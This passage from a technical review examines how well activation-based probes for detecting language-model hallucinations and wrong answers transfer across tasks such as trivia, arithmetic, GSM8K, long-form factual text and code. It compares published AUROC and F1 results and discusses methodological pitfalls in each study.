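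In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader comparison, with ten datasets and four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The datasets include TriviaQA, arithmetic word problems (Math), film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Their best probes are logistic regressions on the tokens of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. These worked very well in-domain, scoring 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on Math for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and 0.83 and 0.95 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

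When the researchers tested each probe on the other datasets, most scores stayed above 0.5. But no score could fall below 0.5, because they recorded the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC. This gave credit to backwards rankings, as OpenHalDet also seems to do. They also chose the token and layer that worked best on the dataset under test. Both the score adjustment and this selection require labels for the new task.

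Even with this help, the transferred probes rarely beat a score that requires no training, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens. A logit is the raw number that the model converts into a token's probability. This score reached 0.71 on Math with Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.89 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a trivia probe that scores 0.70 on mathematics may add no information beyond the model's token scores. The probes did beat this baseline when transferred between some datasets that require similar skills, such as TriviaQA and questions about who played which film role. Transfer between TriviaQA and Math was stronger in one direction than in the other, which Orgad and colleagues could not explain.

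### A trivia probe on five other datasets

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested a simpler detector, their question-only difference-of-means probe, on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 10,000 TriviaQA questions only to choose which layer to read in each model. They divided the remaining trivia questions into five parts, fitted the direction on four, and tested it on the fifth and on five other datasets. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and averaged the results.

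Three of the other datasets test factual knowledge: the birth years of notable people, the countries that cities belong to, and the countries that won particular Olympic gold medals. The fourth consists of single arithmetic operations, such as 5 plus 2 or 531 times 955, and the fifth is GSM8K.

The researchers compared the probe with their text classifier, whose only input is an embedding of the question text. Each cell below gives the probe's AUROC first and the text classifier's second.

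| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Arithmetic | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.88 / 0.67 | 0.84 / 0.45 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.40 | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
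| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.34 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.49 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.45 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.60 |

The trivia direction clearly works on cities, birth years and arithmetic. In several cases it does better there than on trivia, perhaps because questions in a single format differ mainly in difficulty. Its advantage over the text classifier is largest on arithmetic, where the text classifier is close to chance or ranks the questions backwards. The activations therefore contain a signal that predicts success on both trivia and arithmetic and doesn't come from the wording of trivia questions. On Medals the trivia direction's lead is smaller, and with Qwen the text classifier does better.

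Asking Llama 3.3 70B how confident it was that it could answer each arithmetic question worked better than the probe, scoring 0.91 against 0.84. For most of the other models, stated confidence was much less useful on arithmetic.

The highest- and lowest-scoring answers suggest that the direction measures how familiar the model is with the subject of the question. Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", and those questions scored even lower than the ones the models answered incorrectly. For Mistral 7B, the correct birth years with the highest scores were those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Some high-scoring mistakes were near misses, such as 1892 instead of 1882 for A. A. Milne. Familiarity would explain why the direction transfers to cities and people, but it is less obvious why it should help with sums.

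Variety in the training data seems to matter too. Only some of the directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted on the narrower datasets transferred well. The direction fitted on TriviaQA transferred best overall, though not to GSM8K or Medals.

A direction could rank examples well on a new dataset even when its original threshold worked poorly there. With Ministral 8B, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.84 on cities, but a classifier using the trivia threshold was only 50% accurate. Fitting both the direction and the threshold on cities raised accuracy to 77%.

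### What went wrong on GSM8K

On GSM8K, the probe scored between 0.50 and 0.60, and it stayed near chance however many trivia questions the researchers trained it on. They suggest that factual recall and mathematical reasoning may rely on different internal mechanisms. This explanation should be checked against how the models answered the questions.

The prompt asked for a boxed integer and gave three examples with no working. One example asks what a babysitter on $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes, and the answer is just "10". The six models got between 10.7% and 44.3% of the problems right. The distilled DeepSeek model scored highest. Its developers had trained it to reason at length, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues gave it the same kind of prompt as the other models.

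Models typically score this low when they answer without reasoning step by step. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K. Llama got 85% right and Qwen 90% when prompted to reason step by step, but only 9% and 20% when prompted for the answer alone. With the boxed-integer prompt, Llama got 13.3% and Qwen 36.0%, much closer to the results without reasoning.

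The GSM8K column therefore covers multi-step problems that models mostly solved without writing out their working. People rarely use models for mathematics this way, and the errors are probably different from those in written-out solutions. A model that answers at once may be unable to fit all the steps into its internal computation, while a model that writes out its working is more likely to make a mistake at a particular step.

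This leaves two explanations for the probe's failure. Errors in reasoning might lie along a different direction from errors of fact, or the activations at the end of a question might contain little information about whether a calculation that has not yet started will succeed.

The arithmetic results count against the simplest form of the second explanation, because the probe still scored between 0.78 and 0.86 even though the models had not started those calculations either. But the difficulty of a single operation is visible in the question (531 times 955 is harder than 5 plus 2), while the difficulty of a word problem depends more on how the steps fit together.

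Probes fitted on GSM8K give a more direct answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report that classifiers with a direction and threshold from GSM8K itself were right 65% to 67% of the time. Those from TriviaQA were right 50% of the time on all six models. The models failed most of the problems, so a classifier that always predicted failure should have been right 56% to 89% of the time. The uniform 50% therefore suggests that the researchers gave right and wrong answers equal weight. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a balanced accuracy of a converts to an AUROC by

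AUROC = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(a))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 0.66 then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.72. The activations do contain some information about success on GSM8K before the model answers, and the trivia direction misses most of it.

Part of the loss comes from the choice of layer. For Llama 3.3 70B, layer 76 of 80 worked best on TriviaQA, but the trivia direction there scored 0.50 on GSM8K, compared with 0.63 for one at layer 32. For Qwen 2.5 7B, changing from layer 22 to layer 20 raised the GSM8K score from 0.60 to 0.68. Finding these better layers requires labelled GSM8K answers, not just trivia labels. For the smaller Llama model and Mistral 7B, even the best layer scored below 0.60.

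An AUROC of about 0.72 is still modest, so the second explanation is partly right. The probes of Orgad and colleagues show how much a detector improves when it reads the answer rather than only the question. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe fitted on Math scored 0.72 at the end of the question and 0.92 at the exact answer. On TriviaQA, the same change raised the score only from 0.76 to 0.85. Across all four models, the gain was 0.13 to 0.23 on Math and 0.06 to 0.10 on TriviaQA. A probe can apparently detect quite early whether a model has a fact, but it detects a calculation mistake much more easily once the model has made it.

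### Probes that read the finished answer

A probe that reads the finished answer does not need to predict how the work will go, so it should transfer from trivia to mathematics if the probe's timing is the only problem. Azizian and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. In their main experiment, the probes read the token that marks the end of the output. They used a language model to label the answers as right or wrong.

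They trained a separate logistic-regression probe on each of seven datasets and tested every probe on all seven. TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real search queries) and SimpleQA (short factual questions) cover general knowledge. SQuAD has questions about a given passage, and BioASQ has questions about biology and medicine. The two mathematics sets are SVAMP and the more complex GSM8K.

Probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but not reliably between these datasets and either mathematics or biology. The pattern was similar in the other two models, at an earlier layer, and one token before the end. Waiting for the answer before probing is therefore not enough to make a trivia probe work on mathematics. A lack of signal in mathematics can't explain the poor transfer, because SAPLMA scored 0.83 on GSM8K in OpenHalDet when Li and colleagues trained it on that dataset.

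The general-knowledge probes did not transfer well to BioASQ, even though its biology questions are mostly factual. The trivia direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did transfer well to cities and birth years. Their probes read a different position and used a different fitting method, so the two sets of results are hard to compare in detail. But together they suggest that dividing tasks into facts and reasoning is a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer, since results varied even among factual tasks.

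Azizian and colleagues then tested CH-Wang and colleagues' suggestion that more training tasks might help. They trained a linear probe on six of the datasets and tested it on the seventh, for each dataset in turn. Each probe did substantially worse than one trained on the target dataset. This was true even for GSM8K, although the training data included SVAMP, a closely related dataset.

A second experiment asked whether the right direction for a new task might be some combination of the directions for the old ones. The researchers took the six existing directions θ₁ to θ₆ and restricted the new probe to

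θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

They chose the six weights α using labelled answers from the target dataset, an advantage that a true transfer test would not allow. The probe still did worse than an unrestricted probe trained on the same dataset. Some of the useful signal for the new task therefore lay outside the six directions, which is consistent with the low cosine similarity between them.

The researchers also tried a more flexible detector, a mixture of 16 small neural networks with a gating layer that uses the activations to select which networks process each input. In principle, one network could specialise in short factual answers and another in calculations. The mixture did no better on the seventh dataset than a single linear probe trained on the same six. Even when the researchers chose its settings using results from the seventh dataset, it did not match a linear probe trained on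 that dataset.

The strongest evidence for mixed training comes from *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024). It reports that a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, lost 25 percentage points on average when tested on several other datasets. A probe trained on many datasets reached about 70% accuracy on new kinds of task, 14 points more than a probe trained on one dataset. The paper takes this as evidence that models have a representation of truth that is shared across tasks.

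These findings conflict less than they appear to because they compare mixed training with different baselines. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* reports that mixed training works better than training on one unrelated dataset, while Azizian and colleagues report that it works worse than training on the target task. The results of Kadavath and colleagues fit both, as their four-task classifier raised the GSM8K score from 0.62 to 0.75. A varied training set is therefore preferable to trivia alone when no labels exist for the new task, but if even a few hundred of its answers can be labeled, it is probably better to use them, since simple probes need little data.

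### Transfer between reasoning tasks

Another reasoning task might provide better training data for mathematics than trivia does. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested transfer among 25 tasks, including GSM8K, logic puzzles, date calculations, navigation, sarcasm detection and film recommendations. Their results look encouraging, but their probe isn't an error detector in the usual sense.

They first asked a model to solve each question step by step and stored its hidden state (its activations) after each token of the reasoning. They then gave the model the same question with an instruction to answer at once. Just before it answered, they replaced its current hidden state with one from the step-by-step run and let it continue. If the model then answered correctly, they labelled the inserted state "recovering", and otherwise "failed". The probe separates recovering states from failed ones.

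This label can differ from the correctness of the model's own answer. On one arithmetic question with the answer 48, the step-by-step run ended with 80, but some of its hidden states were labelled as recovering. Conversely, a state from early in a successful solution may be labelled as failed because the model has not yet worked out enough to answer.

When tested on the same task they were trained on, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers then tested each task's probe on the 24 other tasks, which gives 600 pairs. For each model, 587 of the 600 scores were above the chance level of 0.5, but most were far from perfect. Scores averaged 0.71 for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen between tasks of the same reasoning type, and 0.65 and 0.62 between tasks of different types.

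Transfer to and from arithmetic was among the weakest. For Llama, probes trained on arithmetic averaged 0.55 to 0.60 on the other types of reasoning, and probes trained on those types averaged 0.55 to 0.63 on arithmetic, compared with 0.62 to 0.75 for transfer among the other types. Probes for Qwen were similarly weak on arithmetic and also did poorly on causal tasks. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that arithmetic may differ because it requires several steps of computation.

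The probes may transfer to nearly every task as much because they detect progress through a solution as because they detect correctness. In any task, states near the end of a chain of reasoning are more likely to contain a worked-out answer. A probe that detected only this stage could score above 0.5 on most tasks and still be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could detect if a reasoning model's own answers were correct. Such models often reach an answer and then try again. The researchers split each long solution where the model changed course, using cues such as "wait" and "alternatively", then merged the pieces so that each chunk contained an intermediate answer. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked these answers against the reference answer. The probe read the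 reasoning model's final layer at the last token of each chunk. It could have a small hidden layer, but for many datasets the search over settings chose a purely linear probe.

The four datasets were GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. The AIME test used only problems from 2025. The AUROCs are for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama 8B.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
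|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| The test dataset itself | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on either GSM8K or MATH worked almost as well on the other, even though MATH is much harder. The probe trained on the logic dataset KnowLogic also did fairly well on mathematics, losing 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.10 on MATH. Mathematics probes scored low on KnowLogic, but even a probe trained on KnowLogic reached only 0.67 there, and the MATH probe scored just 0.04 lower.

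The AIME column deserves less weight because it covers 323 intermediate answers from only 30 problems. The in-domain probe's accuracy, precision and recall imply that only about 38 of those answers (12%) were right, which is too few to distinguish 0.76 from 0.81 reliably.

Probes transferred to AIME from other datasets also gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Calibration error was 0.10 for the probe trained on older AIME problems and between 0.25 and 0.31 for the other three. In the training data, 71% of GSM8K answers and 77% of MATH answers were right, so probes trained on those datasets probably gave AIME answers far too high a probability of being right.

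The scores pool answers from all the problems in a test set, so part of a probe's score can come from detecting which problems are easy. AUROC computed within each problem would better show whether a model could use the probe to decide when to stop.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict, from earlier points in a chunk, whether the next intermediate answer would be right. On MATH, accuracy peaked at 79% near the answer. It was 14 points lower when the probe was applied 10% of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower at 50%, and 5 points lower at 95%. Most of the answers were right, so always guessing "right" would give an accuracy in the same range. AUROC is a better measure, and it also rose towards the answer. Both this rise and the gap that Orgad and colleagues found between the end of the question and the exact answer suggest that some errors become detectable only as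 the model makes them.

Probes transferred well between mathematics datasets in most of the other models. Probes trained on MATH scored 0.82 to 0.89 on GSM8K with all five distilled DeepSeek models. The tables for the larger models appear to repeat the Llama 8B model's in-domain scores, so the drops in score they report are unreliable, but the transfer scores differ from model to model. The exception was QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning rather than by imitating another model's solutions. Its MATH probe scored 0.55 on GSM8K, and its logic probe scored 0.61. The probe trained on QwQ-32B's own GSM8K answers classified 99% of the right answers as correct, but also nearly all of the wrong ones.

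## Between short answers and long-form text

A worked solution in mathematics may run to hundreds of words, but it ends in one answer that someone can mark right or wrong. A long factual text, such as an account of a court case, has no single answer to mark. Most research still scores each response as a whole, as Li and colleagues point out, but a text that mixes true and false statements needs its parts labelled separately, as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies.

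Long-form text can be split into claims, but to check a claim, a researcher usually has to rewrite it as a sentence that stands alone, and the rewritten sentence no longer lines up with the tokens the model wrote. A span, a run of consecutive tokens in the original text, keeps that alignment, so a probe can read each token's activations and be trained on a label for each token.

### An early transfer test with span labels

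CH-Wang and colleagues used span labels in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*. They had Llama-2-13B write summaries of news articles, conversational replies based on a supplied fact, and restaurant descriptions based on a list of attributes. Annotators marked the shortest stretch that would have to change for the source to support the text. If the supplied fact was that three consecutive bowling strikes make a "turkey", and the reply said four, the annotators marked only "four". These labels measure whether the source supports the text, so a true statement that the source doesn't contain also counts as a hallucination.

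The transfer test used a coarser target, which was whether a response contained any hallucination at all. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of errors found). F1 needs a baseline because it depends on how common errors are. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the error rate p, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

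The second column below gives the F1 of random alarms at the best rate the researchers found. For restaurant descriptions, 54% of which contain errors, this F1 is 0.70.

| Test task | Random alarms | Trained on one other task | Trained on both other tasks | Trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.43 | 0.67 (replies), 0.65 (restaurants) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Conversational replies | 0.79 | 0.84 (summaries), 0.81 (restaurants) | 0.84 | 0.93 |
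| Restaurant descriptions | 0.71 | 0.06 (summaries), 0.71 (replies) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The last two rows clearly show the poor transfer that CH-Wang and colleagues report, but transfer to news summaries nearly worked. The F1 of 0.06 is ambiguous, because a probe that almost never flags an error gets a very low F1 even if it ranks the responses well. Only 28% of the summaries contained errors, so a probe trained on them may have flagged too few restaurant descriptions.

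Training a probe on errors that people had planted worked poorly for detecting the model's own, natural errors. On natural errors in restaurant descriptions, a probe trained on planted errors scored 0.71, no better than raising alarms at random, while one trained on natural errors scored 0.90.

### Labelling entities by web search

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a much larger set of natural errors. They checked individual entities, such as names, dates and citations, against facts about the world instead of a source document.

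The researchers started with LongFact, a public set of 2,280 questions that call for long factual answers, and wrote about ten times as many new prompts, including requests for biographies, citations and the facts of court cases. Each model answered a sample of these. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each answer, looked for evidence, and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". They counted the last two as hallucinated.

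Some errors don't fit this scheme. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy is real, but the person may never have joined it. In such cases, Claude sometimes marked the whole phrase. The median span was five tokens long.

A human who checked 50 of the spans agreed with 84% of the labels. For a larger audit, the researchers planted 904 errors in 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling process caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it picked out from unaltered text. Claude correctly labelled every span it picked out that contained a planted error, so the 175 misses were all in spans it never picked out. Such misses don't affect the test scores, which cover only labelled entities. In training they count as correct text, but with a tenth of the weight of an entity token.

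The false flags are more harmful because the test counts them as errors. Suppose a test set has 1,000 entities, of which 300 are wrong. At the audited rate, the labeller would also mark 111 of the 700 correct ones as wrong, and a detector that perfectly separated right from wrong would have an AUROC of 0.86. A probe could score higher only by also predicting the labeller's mistakes, perhaps by giving high scores to true details so obscure that a search finds no evidence for them. This is an inference from the audit, and the rate may differ on natural text. Labels from a second model, Claude Opus 4, gave AUROCs about 0.01 higher on 224 answers, so the results don't depend on one labeller's particular mistakes. However, two models from the same developer may make similar mistakes.

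### From token scores to entity scores

The linear probe is a logistic regression applied to each token's activations at a layer 95% of the way through the model. It estimates the probability pᵢ that token i belongs to a hallucinated entity.

An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Suppose the four tokens of "born in 2002" score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.90, because only the final "02" is wrong. The entity then scores 0.90, whereas the average of 0.30 would hide the error.

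Training uses the same idea. With y = 1 for a hallucinated token or span and 0 otherwise, the loss is

loss = (1 − ω) · Σ aᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σ BCE(y_span, max pᵢ)

BCE is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, equal to −log p when y = 1 and −log(1 − p) when y = 0. The first sum runs over tokens, with a weight aᵢ of 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere, and the second runs over entity spans. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later has to give only one token a high score in each wrong entity, while still scoring every token low in a correct one.

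A second version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's weights. It detects more errors but can alter what the model writes. With no penalty on such changes, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. With a strong penalty, accuracy was 71.2% and the detector's AUROC fell by less than 0.01.

The main probes were trained on about 25,000 answers by five models, roughly 22,000 of them long and 3,000 from TriviaQA. The training data included neither MATH nor HealthBench, a set of medical questions. The table gives AUROCs.

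| Test set | Model | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| LongFact | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
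| TriviaQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| MATH | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes did no worse on medical questions, so a change of subject seems to matter little when the answers stay long. The training-free scores did far worse on long text than on trivia. Asking the model whether its own text contained a hallucination also did far worse, scoring 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA and 0.58 to 0.68 on sentences from long answers. Part of this difference comes from an easy trivia test, because Obeso and colleagues kept only the TriviaQA questions that a model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

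Even the better probes miss many errors. At a threshold that flags 10% of the correct entities in LongFact, the linear probe for the 8B model finds 59% of the wrong ones, and the LoRA probe for the 70B model finds 72%. The researchers also had the 70B model stop and decline to answer whenever a probe scored a token above 0.5. On SimpleQA, this cut wrong answers from about 55% of all questions to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 21% to 10%.

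In these entity tests, the detector also gets the start and end of each entity from the labels. A live system has to find the entities itself or score every token. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses two probes, one to predict whether neighbouring tokens belong to the same entity and another to predict whether the entity is hallucinated.

### Long training data transfers better than short

To test whether cheap trivia labels are enough, Obeso and colleagues trained one set of linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA and another on long-form text from LongFact. On TriviaQA, the LongFact-trained probes scored less than 0.05 below the TriviaQA-trained ones. On LongFact, the TriviaQA-trained probes improved with more training data but stayed about 0.10 behind at every training size.

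The main linear probe scored 0.85 on LongFact. A probe trained on trivia would score about 0.10 lower, near 0.75, which is about the same as perplexity, so there would be no reason to train one.

One likely cause is that long answers contain more varied entities, including citations, quantities and legal details that trivia seldom asks for. The long-text probes also had more labels to learn from, because the comparison matched the number of answers, and a long answer has many labelled entities while a trivia answer has one. The filter on TriviaQA may also matter. It removed every question that the model answered inconsistently, so the trivia probes were trained only on questions the model consistently got right or consistently got wrong.

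The labels also come from different methods, comparison with a reference answer for TriviaQA and Claude's searches for LongFact. A probe trained on LongFact can learn to predict which correct claims Claude wrongly flags, and this can raise its score on the LongFact test. A trivia probe isn't trained on those errors, so some of the 0.10 difference may come from the labelling rather than the length of the text.

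The surrounding text could also change the activations. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, trained probes on the last token of short prepared conversations that ended in a true or false statement. The probes worked on other short conversations but did very poorly when small talk followed the statement. Ending every conversation with the same request to check it for lies restored much of their performance. A request to count letters also helped, though less, which suggests that part of the problem was that the endings differed. Obeso and colleagues' probe reads the activations at the wrong entity itself, so it can't fail in quite this way, but those activations still depend on everything before that entity.

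The experiment changes all of these things at once, in one model and with one dataset of each kind. Training on equal numbers of entities would test the effect of quantity, and labelling both datasets the same way would test the effect of the labels. Until someone runs these tests, the asymmetry is good evidence for including long answers in the training data, though only weak evidence about why they help.

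### The result on MATH

The linear probes scored 0.845 on MATH with the 8B model and 0.864 with the 70B model, although they were trained on no mathematics tasks. By contrast, question-only probes trained on trivia scored close to chance on GSM8K. Obeso and colleagues suggest that their probes may have learned a broader signal of correctness than the one they were trained to detect.

However, the two experiments differ in more than the probe. About 88% of the answers in the training mix were long. The probe also reads the written solution, where many mistakes first become visible. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) finds that probes which read only the prompt perform nearly as well as answer-based methods when answers are short and constrained, but worse on longer, multi-step tasks.

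Reading the solution can't fully explain the better result here, because Azizian and colleagues' probes also read finished answers, and those trained on general knowledge still didn't transfer reliably to mathematics. But their probes read one token at the end of the output, and their general-knowledge training data consisted of short answers. Either difference could explain why they did worse. Testing a probe trained only on TriviaQA on every token of a MATH solution would help separate the two explanations.

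The scoring rule raises another doubt. MATH solutions have no marked entities, so the score for a solution is the highest score of any token in it. A longer solution has more chances to produce a high score, and solutions to hard problems may be both longer and more often wrong. Suppose the token scores were pure noise, drawn independently from the same distribution. The highest score in a pair of solutions would then be equally likely to fall on any token, so a wrong solution of n tokens would outrank a right one of m tokens with probability

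n / (n + m)

If wrong solutions were twice as long as right ones, this useless detector would have an AUROC of 0.67. For it to reach 0.86, wrong solutions would have to be about six times as long. Length could therefore explain part of the result, but probably not all of it. This is inferred from the scoring rule, not measured. Perplexity and token entropy provide a partial check because they use the same scoring rule, and the linear probe beat them by 0.06 to 0.18.

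Surface features carry information about these problems. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, list response length among the cues a detector might exploit. They built a score from features of ten sampled solutions, including hedging words, question marks, step lengths and shared vocabulary. On the same 500 MATH problems, with five other models, it reached 0.67 to 0.80 even after they replaced every final answer with the correct one. They did not test Obeso and colleagues' probe, but a similar text-only score would be a useful baseline for it.

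Semantic entropy also does well on MATH, scoring 0.852 on the 8B model, slightly above the linear probe. With 500 problems, about half of them answered incorrectly, each score would have a standard error of about 0.02, so the two are indistinguishable. Semantic entropy worked better here than on mathematics in OpenHalDet, perhaps because the researchers compared only the final answers from ten samples, not the reasoning behind them. On the 70B model, the linear probe scored 0.07 higher. The probe's clearest advantage is that it takes less compute, since it needs no extra samples.

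### Reading another model's text

A probe usually reads the activations of the model that wrote the text, but it can also read those of a different model that processes the finished text. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five models and tested it on long answers from all five. A probe's AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. This loss is much smaller than the loss when probes trained on trivia are tested on long text.

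Probes attached to larger models did better throughout, and all the probes detected smaller models' errors more easily. A likely reason is that a small model hasn't learned some of the facts that a stronger model states correctly, so its probe flags them as possible errors. This limits how useful a small open model is for checking a much stronger closed one.

Training labels also carry over between models. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B worked about equally well whether it was trained on answers from Mistral or from Llama-3.1-8B. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes for Qwen2.5-7B in the same way, using annotated LongFact answers. In the older study by CH-Wang and colleagues, probes on the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 detected hallucinations in the 13B version's text about as well as probes on the 13B model itself.

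If a model that didn't write the text can be used to find its errors, the signal can't consist only of uncertainty in the model that wrote it. The signal may come from a conflict between the text and what the reading model learned in training, or from wording that tends to accompany invented details.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins. They report that detection using an outside model can match or beat detection using the activations of the model that wrote the text, even when the outside model is smaller. The task is very hard because these tokens are rare. In text from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 265 of 10,985 test tokens (2.4%) began a hallucination. A small neural probe on SmolLM2's own activations had a high AUROC of 0.90, but at its working threshold only 32% of its alarms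 were correct and it found 39% of the starting points.

### Claim and token detectors outside their training data

Detectors trained on long text don't always work when the task changes again. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) reports good results for its claim-level detectors across subjects and languages, but it tests them only on claims in written answers. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned small language models to read a finished solution and score every token. They trained them only on mathematics solutions by GPT-4o-mini, in which several stronger models had marked errors.

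On physics, graduate-level science and finance questions, the detector clearly outperformed the same model without the training. It also held up on mathematics solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but did much worse on those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its F1 for finding the wrong tokens in flawed mathematics solutions was 65% for GPT-4o-mini's solutions and 41% for Gemini's. Adding Gemini's solutions to the training data, along with programs by both models, raised the Gemini figure only to 42%, so Gemini's mistakes may just be harder to locate.

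On programs written by GPT-4o-mini, the detector trained on mathematics had an F1 of 49% on one set of coding problems and 41% on another. Adding programs to the training data raised these scores to 74% and 70% and left the score on mathematics unchanged. The retrained detector also flagged more tokens in correct programs, about 5% and 6% instead of 1%, at the same fixed threshold of 0.5. Some of the apparent failure on code may therefore come from scores that were too low for the threshold rather than from an inability to rank wrong tokens above right ones.

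## Transfer into code and between kinds of code

Code is useful for studying transfer because a benchmark's tests can label thousands of programs without a human or language-model judge.

Code is also hard for a detector, because a wrong program can look just like a right one. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, show a model's answer to a HumanEval task that asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting from zero. The program is fluent and runs without errors, but its loop starts at position 1 instead of 0, so it adds up the odd numbers at odd positions. It returns the correct answers for (3, 3) and (2, 4), which are 3 and 0, but for (5, 8, 7, 1) it returns 1 instead of 12. The program would pass any test suite that has no case like the last one.

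Tests also give the whole program one label, without showing which line is wrong. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* uses patches to label individual lines. Stronger models search for the smallest change that makes a failing program pass, and the tokens they change count as wrong.

### From trivia, mathematics and ordinary text to code

Very few experiments have tested a trivia-trained detector on programs. The clearest result comes from Kadavath and colleagues, whose classifier scored 0.69 on Python functions after training on TriviaQA alone. The classifier read only the question, so its score is weak evidence of how an ordinary probe would perform on a finished program. Nobody appears to have published the direct test, which would train a linear probe on trivia answers and then use it to score programs that a test suite has marked.

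TokenHD, the token-level detector that Min and colleagues trained on mathematics, scored a lower F1 on programs written by GPT-4o-mini than on mathematics. This F1 is calculated over the tokens of flawed answers. For example, if a flawed program has 10 wrong tokens and the detector flags 8 tokens, including 4 of the wrong ones, precision is 4/8, recall is 4/10, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.44.

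The detector did even worse on programs written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, with an F1 of 22% and 28% on two sets of coding problems. Adding programs to the training data raised these scores to 68% and 57%, but the detector then flagged 9% to 10% of the tokens in correct programs. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet labeled which tokens were wrong for this test, so the scores measure agreement with their labels, not with a test suite.

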